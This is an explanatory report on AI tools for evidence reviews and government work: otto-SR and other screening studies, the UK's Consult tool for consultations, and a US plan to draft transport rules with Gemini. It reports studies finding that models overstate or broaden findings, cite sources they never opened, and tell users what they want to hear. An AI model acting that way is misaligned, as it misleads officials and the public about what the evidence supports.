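The IPCC's chapter on Asia received 1,553 comments but did not address the few that could have prevented the glacier error. An AI system can read that much text in minutes, and governments have begun to pay for reviews that use this speed. In October 2025 Britain started METIUS, a five-year, £11.5 million programme that combines AI with human experts to produce reviews for policymakers. *AI investment to transform global policy with scientific evidence*, an announcement by UKRI, the main public funder of British research, says that Queen's University Belfast leads the programme and that its projects will cover education, crime, climate and international development. METIUS belongs to an international alliance whose funders have committed $126 million to "living" reviews, which researchers update as new studies appear.

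### From the search to the written review

*Why can't epidemiology be automated (yet)?* explains that a model can help prepare a search by listing synonyms and suggesting search terms. But a search with better terms will still miss unpublished trials, such as some trials of Tamiflu and antidepressants.

AI can help with screening in two ways. In the older method, a person labels a sample of records as relevant or not, and a program uses the labels to rank the rest. The person then reads down the list and must decide when to stop. In the newer method, the reviewers give a language model their criteria and each record's title and abstract, and the model returns a decision to keep or discard the record. *PARIS* (2026), a paper about one AI review system, describes an earlier test of 18 models on three reviews. The models saved between 33% and 93% of one reviewer's work, depending strongly on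 how the researchers phrased the criteria.

For data extraction, a model reads each paper that survives screening and records the number of participants, the results and other details. *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3* reports that some early systems took whatever outcome a paper called its main one, although a review needs the outcome that its own question is about. Such a system would have copied the replacement outcome from the antidepressant articles whose authors had replaced a failed outcome with a better one.

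Reviewers judge the risk of bias by answering set questions about each study. In a test on 30 trials that *PARIS* also describes, models agreed with experts on 84.5% to 89.5% of these separate judgements. That leaves more room for error than it seems to, because one trial needs several judgements. With five of them, each 87% likely to be right and independent of the others, the chance of getting a whole trial right is only about half:

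0.87⁵ ≈ 50%

Ordinary statistical software can then combine the results, but a person or a model must still make choices like those that led to 9,216 analyses of two alcohol drugs. Finally, a model can write up the results, which takes a different skill from finding and copying them.

### The otto-SR study

The best-known attempt to automate most of this work is otto-SR, a system built by a team under Christian Cao at the University of Toronto. The team first released its study, *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, in June 2025 and later revised it. The team tested otto-SR in four phases and compared it with graduate-level human researchers in the first two.

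In the first phase, otto-SR and the human researchers screened 32,357 records from five published reviews. The study judged both against the decisions that the original reviewers had made after reading the full papers. The AI system kept 96.7% of the relevant studies (its sensitivity), compared with 81.7% for the humans. Both discarded about 98% of the irrelevant records, so the AI system did not achieve its higher sensitivity by keeping everything.

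In the second phase, otto-SR correctly extracted 93.1% of 4,495 pieces of data from 495 studies, compared with 79.7% for the humans. To decide which answers were correct in this phase, the researchers checked the original reviews' data without knowing which source each answer came from. In the third phase, otto-SR judged the risk of bias in 345 studies. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the reference judgements, it scored 0.98 for randomised trials and 0.95 for observational studies, but only 0.74 for studies of diagnostic tests.

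The last phase is the most relevant to governments, because the team checked whether the conclusions changed. Otto-SR redid and updated the main analysis of 12 Cochrane reviews, starting from 146,276 records. It found 114 eligible studies, while the original reviews had included 64, and in most of the reviews it did not wrongly exclude any. With the new set of studies, two results became statistically significant and one stopped being significant. Statistical significance therefore changed in a quarter of the reviews, although a very small change in a result can be enough to cause this.

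Two people had checked the screening and extraction before the team ran these final calculations, so the new results came from AI and human reviewers together. The abstract Cao presented at a conference in May 2026 omits this check and describes the performance as "superhuman". It also says two days of computing replaced about 12 "work-years", a figure that assumes one year of work per review.

Other researchers cannot easily repeat the test because, according to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, the system's developers had not released it to the public as of 2026. According to the same page, otto-SR uses models such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which dates from early 2025. Better models have appeared since, so its scores are probably below what AI can now achieve.

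### Other tests of screening

Results from other teams vary more. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* tested three models on five reviews in 2026. Two of them, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, kept at least 90% of the relevant studies in every review when they screened titles and abstracts. The third, Qwen 2.5, saved the most work but kept only 77% to 89%. In *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model*, researchers refined their instructions until the model kept every study that belonged in a living review, while cutting the screening work by about 80%. Results were much worse in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, a review that used two models running on the researchers' own computers. The models kept 67.5% and 80% of the relevant studies, and the researchers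 decided that neither should discard records unsupervised.

Sensitivity, the share of relevant records found, is a better measure of screening than accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right. In one of the five reviews in the 2026 test, only 20 of 3,966 records were relevant, so a program that discarded every record would have been 99.5% accurate without finding any relevant ones. *PARIS* mentions an evaluation of GPT-4 in which some apparently human-level scores fell once the researchers adjusted for this imbalance and for lucky guesses. Other teams report an F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of kept items that are relevant. *ReviewPilot* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports F1 scores of at most 0.776 for screening and 0.788 for extraction on expert reviews in epidemiology. The system it describes gives a reason for each screening decision and a source for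 each extracted value, so a person can check them.

Many of the published scores for these systems may be too high. If researchers adjust a model's instructions until it does well on a set of records, and then report its score on those same records, the score can be higher than it would be on new ones. Researchers can avoid this by setting some records aside for testing before they adjust anything. *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues) examined 229 studies containing 440 tests. In 99.8% of the tests, the researchers did not report having fixed the test set beforehand. Some may have done so without mentioning it, but readers cannot tell. In 65% of the tests, the researchers claimed that the model had outperformed whatever they compared it with.

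Reviewers have started to rely on AI screening in published work. *Continuous glucose monitoring for diabetes prevention in adults with prediabetes*, a 2026 review, used Claude Sonnet 5 to screen 436 records. The model removed 8 duplicates, excluded 339 records and left 89 for people to read. Nobody checked the exclusions one by one at the time. Two authors later rescreened a random sample of 100 excluded records and found that 2 should have been kept.

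An error rate of 2% sounds reassuring, but it applies to the discarded records, most of which were irrelevant anyway. Across all 339, it would mean about seven wrong exclusions, and with a sample this small the true number could be as high as 24. Even if all 89 records that the model kept were relevant, seven misses would put its sensitivity at:

89 ÷ (89 + 7) ≈ 93%

It would be lower if some of the 89 were irrelevant. The authors deserve credit for measuring the problem and publishing the result, which lets readers do this calculation.

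### Four missing studies

None of these percentages shows which studies a model loses. Suppose that a ministry again funds programmes whose average effect is above 0.30, and that 100 equally precise studies have measured the effect of a job-training scheme. In 58 of them the effect was 0.50, and in 42 it was zero:

(58 × 0.50 + 42 × 0) ÷ 100 = 0.29

The ministry should refuse to fund the scheme. Now suppose that an AI system screens the literature and keeps 96 of the 100 studies. If it loses four at random, it will probably lose a mixture of good and null results, and the average will stay close to 0.29. The average rises above 0.30 only if all four happen to be null results, which has a probability of about 3%. But if the system tends to lose null results, perhaps because their abstracts say less about the scheme, the average becomes:

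29 ÷ 96 ≈ 0.302

The ministry then funds the scheme. The same thing happens if the system handles Portuguese badly and the four lost papers are Brazilian trials that found no effect. The system's sensitivity is 96% in every case.

In this example, losing four null results out of 100 raises the average by only about 4%, which would change only a close decision. A few losses can do more damage in two common situations. The first is a small review. The 12 Cochrane reviews that otto-SR redid had included 64 studies in total, or about five each, so a single miss could remove a fifth of the evidence. The second is a question that only a few of the studies address. If only five of the 100 job-training studies recorded whether people ended up in worse jobs, and the four lost papers are among them, the system has kept 96% of the studies overall but only 20% of those on that harm.

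An evaluator can measure the direction of the errors by comparing the missed studies with the others by result, language, country and funder, or by redoing the meta-analysis to see whether its answer changes. Otto-SR's fourth phase redid the meta-analysis. Its first three phases measured only the rate of error, as did the tests of Llama, Gemini and Qwen, the living review, *ReviewPilot* and the check on the glucose-monitoring review. The emergency-department review also reported only rates, but it recommended that future studies report patterns in what models miss. This would take little extra work, since anyone who has calculated sensitivity already has a list of the missed studies.

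### Summaries that go further than the studies

Errors in summaries can also lean in one direction. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) measured overgeneralisation in 4,900 summaries by ten models. The models summarised 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and some also summarised 100 full medical articles.

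Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three ways a summary can broaden a finding. It can drop limits on which people or how many people a result applied to, turn a past result ("reduced") into a general truth ("reduces"), or turn a description into a recommendation. One abstract reported that two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. Another paper stated only that its findings had implications for government communicators. Claude 2's summary stated that communicators "should consider" more formal designs, which a busy official could easily read as the study's advice.

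Only 20% of the original medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion of this kind. The table shows how often the summaries contained one, first when Peters and Chin-Yee simply asked for a summary, and then when they told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
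| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Peters and Chin-Yee found that asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more likely in every model they tried it on except Claude. Across the models, it nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. They could only guess why. Reducing the randomness with which a model picks its words worked better, but ordinary chatbot users often cannot change that setting.

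Peters and Chin-Yee also counted summaries that were narrower than the original. With the simple request, ChatGPT-4o broadened the conclusions of 48 medical abstracts and narrowed those of three. Careless mistakes would have been split more evenly between broadening and narrowing, as they were with Claude 2, which broadened 10 of 200 conclusions and narrowed 13. One possible explanation for ChatGPT-4o's tendency to broaden is that people who rate answers during a model's training prefer confident, widely applicable ones.

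For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared three models' summaries with those that experts had written for NEJM Journal Watch. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The paper's abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which treats odds as probability, the same error as in the BMJ's report on passive smoking. The experts were also a demanding comparison, because a university press office might have exaggerated more.

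A weakness of the method is that it counts a change of tense or a missing number as a broader claim even when the evidence would support that claim. Changing "lowered" to "lowers", for example, may not mislead anyone. The recommendations matter more to a government, but in Peters and Chin-Yee's breakdown for the older models, they were much rarer than the other two changes.

### What newer models do with the evidence

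Peters and Chin-Yee tested models between January 2024 and March 2025, so their rates describe older models. They found that newer models tended to do worse than older ones, but that trend may not have continued. People who write about AI often ignore such limits. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimated that in 52.5% of the abstracts in its sample of AI evaluations, researchers drew a conclusion about AI in general from the particular model they had tested.

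Some newer evidence suggests that the underlying problem remains. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that two leading models read unquantified statements, such as "exercise improves sleep", more broadly than scientists may intend, so the models might broaden a finding even when they copy its form.

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) came closest to a rerun on recent models in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, which tests whole research reports. They asked seven AI systems to search for sources and write reports with citations. They then used models to extract each report's main conclusions and search all the cited documents for evidence on both sides. Another model scored each conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading), where 3 or more meant the conclusion materially overstated the evidence.

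On the largest of four question sets, 27% of the conclusions by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3 or more, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Ministers ask many comparative questions, such as which of two methods is more promising. These seemed to produce more overstatement, because the systems dropped qualifications to justify a choice.

These figures may be somewhat high, because a person who scored a sample of the same conclusions agreed with only 62% of the model's scores of 3 or more. Many of the examples also concern machine learning rather than public policy. The method detects only conclusions that are stronger than the evidence, so it cannot show how often a system is too cautious, whereas Peters and Chin-Yee could compare errors in both directions.

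Part of the cause was that the systems seldom opened the documents they cited. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of them and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%, and otherwise they relied on the short extracts that a search returns. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave both models the full documents and told them to match the strength of each claim to the evidence, the share of overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Neither the documents nor the instructions alone achieved nearly as much. The older finding that asking for accuracy backfires is therefore not a reason for officials to avoid giving instructions, as long as the model also has the evidence it needs to follow them.

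Writing a policy brief adds the problem of choosing what to include. *Sci2Pol* (Wu, Furnas and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on tasks based on 85 scientific papers whose authors had also written a policy brief. The models often left out a study's essential results or methods, invented numbers and made vague recommendations. Those models are also out of date, but the best ones still seem to have difficulty choosing what matters. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, gave six models, including the two that led its own index of AI capabilities, tasks from its staff's work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard the group expects of its employees. In research tasks, the models had trouble picking out the key findings, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

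A month earlier, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average grade on such tasks, at 65%. Epoch AI's grades measure overall quality, so they do not show whether the findings that models overlook tend to support the same conclusion.

### The Foreign Office pilot

Most research for ministers is quicker and messier than a Cochrane review. Britain's Foreign Office commissions short reviews on development and diplomacy through a programme called K4DD, which normally delivers them within one or two months. *Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools* (Avis, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which ten K4DD researchers used AI on 19 of the programme's outputs between October 2024 and April 2025. Fifteen were rapid evidence reviews, each based on six days of desk research.

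The researchers tried a general chat tool, a research assistant that searches academic databases and extracts data, and a program designed for systematic reviews. They used the systematic review program on only one output, so the pilot provides little evidence about it. For each output they commented on the tool's quality, validity, relevance, verifiability and speed. Avis and colleagues classed 34% of the 95 comments as positive, 20% as negative and 46% as mixed. Comments on speed were the most favourable, with 44% positive and 6% negative. Comments on quality were more often negative (28%) than positive (22%).

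These are users' opinions. Nobody counted the studies that the tools missed, so the pilot didn't measure how often the tools erred or in which direction. It is more useful as a record of where researchers used AI. They used the chat tool mostly to get to know a topic and clarify the question, and they found all the tools less useful for judging the quality of sources or writing the review. This puts AI at the framing stage, where it can affect every later step and leaves little trace in the finished text.

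Many of the tools require users to own the copyright in any document they upload, which rules out most journal articles. One researcher noted that quality improved when the tool had access to full papers, which is consistent with what Singha Roy and colleagues later found.

The tools in the pilot are also old, and opinions of AI were already changing during it. None of the ten researchers described themselves as "careful optimists" about AI at the start, but three did by the end. Avis and colleagues also mention two academics who ran an experiment in 2023 and advised against using ChatGPT for literature reviews. When the two repeated the experiment two years later with the newer Deep Research tool, they strongly recommended using it.

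### Are AI reviews already better than human ones?

For an official, the alternative to an AI review is usually one done in a hurry by a small team, one that is several years out of date, or none at all. Against that standard, AI has a strong case. Otto-SR missed about three in every 100 relevant studies, while trained people missed 18, and it made about a third as many mistakes in copying data. In three of 12 Cochrane reviews, its work helped to change whether a result was significant, so leaving human reviews as they are also carries a risk. Experts may also prefer the way AI summaries are written. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026) reports a study in which specialists in four fields preferred summaries by OpenScholar, a model built for this purpose, to those by PhD students and postdoctoral researchers. Each OpenScholar summary cost less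 than a penny.

In the job-training example, if human reviewers lose 18 of the 100 studies at random, the average of the other 82 has about a 15% chance of rising above 0.30 and misleading the ministry. If an AI system loses four at random, the chance is 3%, so the ministry should choose the AI system. But if the four studies the system misses are always null results, it will mislead the ministry every time, and the human team is the safer choice even though it misses more studies.

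Human errors can also be systematically biased. Reviewers who read only English will miss the same Brazilian trials, and the US foster-care clearinghouse has a policy of excluding some studies by language. So the possibility of such bias is not a reason to prefer human reviewers by default.

The evidence shows that a good AI system can screen records and extract data better than typical trained researchers, at least on the kinds of health question in the otto-SR study. That is a good reason to use AI for those two steps, but not for the whole review, because people had already framed the questions that otto-SR answered. Experts' preference for a summary doesn't show that it is faithful to its sources, since a confident overstatement can be more pleasant to read than a careful sentence. When recent models were tested on summaries and briefs, they often claimed more than their sources supported,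 and they did much better when someone gave them the full documents.

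## AI tools for consultations, briefings and draft rules in Britain and the United States

Ministers rely on public consultations and officials' briefings as well as research. Before it changes a policy, the British government often asks the public for comments, and officials summarise the replies. Officials also draft the rules. The British and US governments now use AI for some of this work. Britain has published evaluations of its main consultation tool, while journalists revealed many details of a US plan to draft transport rules with AI.

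### How Consult sorts the public's replies

British central government runs about 600 consultations a year. According to *Building better government*, the website of the government's Incubator for AI, people send in about 23 million answers to individual questions. Analysing them by hand takes about 75,000 working days and costs about £20 million.

Officials usually analyse consultation responses by reading some of them and drawing up a list of themes. A team then reads every response and records which themes it contains. The Incubator built a tool called Consult to do most of this with a language model. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) described the steps in *Consult*, a public record it issued in May 2025. The model adds background to the consultation question and labels each response as for or against the proposal. It then lists the themes in each batch of responses,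 merges the lists and rewords the themes in neutral language. For a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, the themes might include "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper". Finally, the model records which themes apply to each response and gives a reason. A dashboard shows officials how often each theme came up.

Staff can correct Consult's work at two points. Before Consult sorts the responses, policy officials approve the list of themes and can add, merge, split or remove them. Afterwards, reviewers can read each response beside the themes Consult assigned to it and change any they disagree with. In 2025 the UK government promised that officials would "always review the themes" and how the tool sorts responses into them.

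Consult has supported 38 live consultations in ten departments, according to the UK government's *Innovation and prototyping*. The government plans to offer Consult to all central departments from 2027.

### How often Consult and people agreed

The first live test was a Scottish Government consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, *Consult Evaluation*, 2025). The second was a call for evidence on the water industry (UK government, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*). The largest was a consultation on disability benefits, in which 125 people checked more than 87,000 answers (Incubator for AI, *Consult Evaluation*, 2025).

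All three used the F1 score, which is 1 for perfect agreement and falls when Consult misses a theme or adds a wrong one. If Consult assigns themes A and B, and the reviewer thinks A, B and C apply, the score is 0.8.

| Consultation | Consult and a reviewer | Two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | 0.81, from an earlier test |
| Water industry | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits | 0.82 | 0.71 |

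On these figures, Consult agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. But reviewers in the Scottish and disability tests saw Consult's ticks before making their own decisions, and a hurried reviewer may accept a tick they would not have made themselves.

Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose that any two judges, human or AI, would agree on 60% of responses if they worked separately. Suppose also that each reviewer accepts Consult's ticks without thinking on 30% of responses, chosen at random. Consult and a reviewer will then seem to agree on:

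0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 72%

Two reviewers will both accept the ticks without thinking on 9% of responses, and will agree on 60% of the rest:

0.09 + 0.91 × 0.60 ≈ 64%

In the disability test, Consult and a human reviewer assigned the same themes to 73% of responses, while two human reviewers agreed on 65%. The evaluation could therefore have produced almost the same result even if Consult were no more reliable than a person.

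This does not mean the reviewers were careless. They added about 19,000 ticks and removed about 6,500, and they spent longer on longer answers. Their median time was 19 seconds, but many answers were short, and those that took 10 to 20 seconds to review averaged 33 words. A better test would have some reviewers start with no ticks. DSIT also describes a small 2024 study in which two policy advisers and the AI each sorted the same responses, and a senior adviser supplied the correct answers. The AI matched the senior adviser's themes 62% of the time, and the two advisers matched them 70% to 73% of the time. At the time, Consult used GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

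The disability scores also come from different rounds of the test. The score for two reviewers is from the first, and Consult's is from the second, after officials had given more feedback on the themes, and better themes are easier for anyone to apply. The Incubator for AI separately analysed replies from a campaign website, and Consult's scores on these rose between rounds. In the first round, Consult scored 0.42 and 0.46 against the reviewers, slightly below the reviewers' score of 0.48 against each other. In the second, it scored 0.86 against a single reviewer.

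The UK government's announcement about the water test used a more flattering comparison. Consult agreed with "one or both" of two groups of experts almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. But matching either of two groups is easier than matching a particular one. A third group of people who matched each of the others 55% of the time could have matched at least one of them as much as 77% of the time. Consult's 83% is still higher, but by much less than the announcement implies.

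In the disability evaluation, the Incubator compared Consult's errors for respondents with and without a disability, a check that most tests of AI screening lack. It found almost no difference, with F1 scores of 0.819 and 0.815, so the tool did not seem to misread disabled people's answers more often than others'.

### How the choice of themes changes what ministers hear

An F1 score measures how well Consult applies a list of themes, so it can score well even if the list is misleading. Suppose 1,000 people respond to a plan to charge drivers for entering a town centre. 250 welcome cleaner air and 360 object to the cost: 140 on behalf of commuters, 120 on behalf of shops and 100 on behalf of disabled drivers. If officials approve a single theme called "cost", the minister will read that cost was the most common theme, at 36%. If they split it into three themes, cleaner air comes first at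 25%, ahead of the cost to commuters at 14%. Consult could get a perfect F1 score in both cases.

In the Scottish consultation, officials split a theme about all legally protected characteristics, such as age and disability, into one theme for each. They had a good reason, because they knew what decisions the analysis had to inform. But the people who choose the themes may also have written the proposal under consultation.

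Some views can be lost before the sorting starts if the list of themes omits them. Scottish reviewers marked 793 answers as "Other", often because a point was missing from the list, while Consult had used that label only 47 times. Makinson and colleagues concluded that the tool rarely detects when a theme is missing. Most of the missing themes had been in Consult's original, longer list, which the tool and the officials then shortened. The reviewers later thought they should have trusted the AI's original themes more. One also said that starting from the AI's themes stopped people from "projecting your own preconceived ideas".

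Sorting errors can also change the order of the themes. In an example from Makinson and colleagues, Consult ranked theme A first with 318 mentions and theme B second with 277. After reviewers corrected the sorting, B came first with 329 and A second with 250, so a minister who asked only for the public's main point would have received a different answer. On average, themes moved by about one place or less, and Makinson and colleagues describe the effect on rankings as negligible.

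The consultation on disability benefits shows why it matters whether officials keep themes that do not answer the question. The Department for Work and Pensions asked how to support people who would lose a benefit called Personal Independence Payment under a planned change. Its *Government Response to the Pathways to Work Consultation* (2025) reports that the most common reply was to keep the existing rules, which the department had not asked about. If officials had kept only the themes that answered the question, ministers would have read about ideas such as alternative financial support, which 8% of responses mentioned, but might have missed the most common reply.

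The department wrote that "over half" of responses (52%) made this demand. Its table shows 5,917 responses out of a stated total of 12,526, which is 47%, so the department seems to have calculated the percentage from a smaller total. For another question, about how to run a scheme that helps disabled people at work, 64% of responses came under "Other". The department used that label both for less common themes and for replies that did not really answer the question, so a reader cannot tell which made up most of the 64%.

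Counts also depend on which groups organise campaigns. The Independent Water Commission (2025) received 50,114 responses, but only 1,769 (less than 4%) came from outside four campaigns. It reported some of the campaign replies separately and noted where they had greatly increased the numbers. Its experts also read each long submission from companies, regulators and charities.

The *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report* (2025), by the innovation charity Nesta, describes what 144 members of the public thought of Consult after discussing it in small groups. Two thirds agreed it would benefit consultations, and 85% chose human oversight as a necessary safeguard. Nesta advised departments to record how they decide on themes and to tell the public when they are using AI. A published list of the themes that officials added, merged or removed would let outsiders detect the kind of change in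 the town-centre example.

### Briefings and quick evidence reviews

The Incubator also built Redbox, a chat tool that helped officials summarise long documents and draft briefing notes. More than 6,000 people used it and sent 1.3 million messages. The Incubator retired it in 2025 because departments could by then buy similar tools, such as Microsoft Copilot. A government trial suggested that Copilot could save each official two weeks a year.

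These figures measure use and time but not what the summaries left out. A briefing is also harder to evaluate than a consultation tool because there is no agreed list of points it should contain. An evaluator could give the same documents to officials with and without the tool, then ask someone else to check their briefings for missing caveats.

The Department for Business and Trade kept its own version of Redbox, now called DBT Assist. It includes a tool that checks the written advice officials send to ministers (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026, *From Redbox to DBT Assist*). One policy adviser liked how it "challenges the clarity of argument and evidence bases". Using AI to critique advice seems safer than using it to write advice, because the official has already written the draft and can reject a bad comment. But a tool that sees only the draft may not notice a missing study.

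The same department has built a prototype for quick research reviews, called rapid evidence assessments. An official enters a question, and the tool suggests themes and a structure for the review, searches databases such as OpenAlex, a large index of research, and returns a table of relevant papers. One early user said that it provides "a solid evidence base within minutes". The tool discards any paper without an abstract, according to *Transforming Rapid Evidence Assessments with Artificial Intelligence* (Lamond, Illescue and Pawelek, 2025). This could remove older papers and government reports more often than recent journal articles, and users cannot tell from the table which papers are missing.

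Nesta's Policy Atlas also scores how strong the evidence is. A score can stop an official from treating a small pilot like a large trial. But it also means that the tool appraises the studies, and if it gives low scores to those that found no effect, it could bias the evidence, as a human reviewer's quality standard can.

### The plan to draft transport rules with Gemini

In January 2026 ProPublica, an American news organisation, reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with its own version of Google's Gemini model. ProPublica based its report on department records and interviews with six staff members. The department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals.

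More than 100 employees watched a demonstration of Gemini in December 2025. One recalled the presenter saying that it could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. The presenter asked the audience for a topic, typed in some keywords and got a document that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, in which an agency explains a planned rule and invites comments. One employee remembered that it seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, which is the part that airlines and railways would have to obey. The 80% to 90% figure is therefore weak evidence of how much of the difficult work Gemini can do.

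The presenter reportedly dismissed most of the explanatory part of a rule as "word salad". That part gives the agency's reasons, which courts examine if someone challenges the rule. He did not seem worried that Gemini might make things up, because staff would correct its drafts.

At a meeting in January, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, set a target of 30 days from an idea to a full draft ready for review by the White House's regulatory office. Rules can take months or years to write. Zerzan said getting a draft out of Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. According to notes of the meeting, he also said "We want good enough" and that the department did not need a perfect rule, or even a very good one.

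Several employees objected that rule writers need to know the subject, the existing regulations and the case law, and that mistakes could injure or kill people. One called the plan "wildly irresponsible". Mike Horton, the department's acting head of AI until August 2025, compared it to using "a high school intern" to write rules. That comparison may underrate Gemini, since current models can draw on far more law and engineering than an intern can. The stronger objection is that the department may have too few people to check the drafts. It had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since President Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers.

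Most of these details come from people who opposed the plan or from their memories of a presentation, and the department did not respond to ProPublica's questions. The plan may also have been less advanced than Zerzan suggested. He called the department the "point of the spear" for federal use of AI, but one senior technology official in the administration thought such claims were mostly marketing.

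The department had already used AI to draft a rule for the Federal Aviation Administration, according to an employee who knew about it. The rule was still unpublished in January, and ProPublica did not identify it, so it is hard for outsiders to check the agency's published rules for the model's mistakes. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) describes fears that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. Former officials have also warned that courts might overturn AI-drafted rules, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).

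### Choosing which rules to repeal

AI can also influence which rules an agency reconsiders. In July 2025 The Washington Post reported on a leaked presentation by the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body. The presentation proposed using AI to help eliminate half of all federal regulations. The AI would also draft the documents for each repeal, and lawyers would edit them. The lawyer Jordan Ascher writes in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) that the Treasury has since reported a tool that can identify regulations for repeal and draft regulatory documents.

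A numerical target can force mistakes however good the model is. Suppose an agency has 1,000 rules, of which 200 are obsolete. If the target is half, the model must list 500, including at least 300 useful ones. If the target rests on a belief that most rules are unnecessary, officials have settled the main question before the model reviews any of them.

The way officials phrase a request also affects the answer. Ascher warns that models tend to tell users what they want to hear and will produce weak but plausible arguments on request. If officials ask a model for reasons to repeal a rule, it will usually produce some. Ascher recommends also asking for the strongest objections and showing the instructions to whoever reviews the answer. For a repeal list, the reviewer would also need to see the case for keeping each rule.

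### Testing, disclosure and time to check

Britain has been much more open about Consult than the US Department of Transportation has been about its plan. The Incubator published its evaluations, including low scores such as those for the campaign replies, and made the code public. The Department for Work and Pensions and the water commission both told readers that they had used the tool. Britain's Department for Transport has built its own consultation tool and published a technical evaluation, *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation*. By contrast, the 80% to 90% figure for Gemini was a presenter's claim, and the public learned of it from staff who spoke to a journalist.

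The comparison is partly unfair to the United States, because it is much easier to score how well a tool sorts comments than how well it writes a rule. Britain has published much less about the accuracy of its briefing and evidence tools, which are closer to Gemini in the work they do. US agencies also have to list many of their uses of AI, and the Treasury itself disclosed its repeal tool. Few of the rules on AI decisions would require either government to do more, since none of these tools is used to decide a particular person's case.

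The two governments also differ in how much time they leave for checking. In the Scottish test, reviewers looked at every response. For the water industry, Consult sorted the replies in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. If that was the total staff time, and each check took 23 seconds, as in Scotland, the experts could have checked about 3,400 answers. That would be a reasonable sample for estimating the error rate, but it would leave most answers unchecked.

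The American target leaves up to 30 days for each rule, which may be enough for a simple one. The difficulty comes when many drafts arrive together. An employee who gets a draft every 20 minutes could produce 24 in an eight-hour day. If a lawyer needs ten working days to check each one properly, that single day's drafts will take:

24 × 10 = 240 working days

That is about a year's work. Ascher argues that agencies should therefore use AI only as much as they can check its output, and should avoid tasks that take as long to check as to do. A lawyer can quickly confirm that a draft describes one court ruling correctly, but would struggle to confirm that it is consistent with every relevant ruling. By contrast, Justin Ubert, an official at the transportation department's transit agency, noted that many people see humans as a "choke point" and predicted that humans would eventually just monitor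 "AI-to-AI interactions".

### The officials' case for AI summaries

British officials argue that the old way of analysing consultations is slow and error-prone. They are right about the speed, since in the 2024 test Consult took 3 minutes to do what took people 6 hours. But choosing the themes still took a lot of work. The Scottish reviewers found it exhausting, and Makinson and colleagues judged the process unsustainable for future consultations.

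The government also says that Consult could save 75,000 working days a year. That is its estimate of the total time needed for manual analysis, so the saving would be that large only if nobody checked Consult's work. Spending 19 seconds on each of the 23 million answers would take reviewers about 16,000 working days, and the real figure would be higher because about a fifth of checks took more than a minute. Even if checking took twice the 16,000 days, the government would save more than half of the time and still keep its promise to review how Consult sorts the responses.

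The evaluations also support the claim that people are inconsistent. Two reviewers agreed on only 55% to 65% of responses, and in the 2024 test people made procedural errors, such as skipping a response, in about 2.5% of cases. A single model may apply a theme more consistently than a team of officials. But a model that misapplies a theme may repeat the mistake thousands of times, whereas different people's mistakes partly cancel out. In the Scottish question where the top two themes changed places, one theme accounted for more than half of the ticks that reviewers removed.

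Officials also hope that more of the public's views will reach the people who make policy. DSIT describes the reports from manual analysis as "often very text heavy", and busy ministers may well leave them unread. A dashboard that shows the main themes and lets officials open the original responses could be an improvement. Scottish staff said Consult let them consider the implications sooner. But the Scottish and disability evaluations did not measure whether ministers read the results or changed a policy because of them.

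The government itself has claimed that Consult affected a decision. DSIT states that the tool "does not make any policy decisions", yet the announcement about the water test says that the technology "helped to speed up the government's decision to abolish Ofwat", the water regulator. Both statements can be true, because a tool can influence a decision without making it. The evaluations support using Consult to sort large numbers of responses, as long as officials check a sample without seeing how the tool sorted it and publish how they chose the themes. They provide no evidence about how well a model can write a safety rule.

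## Invented citations in government reports

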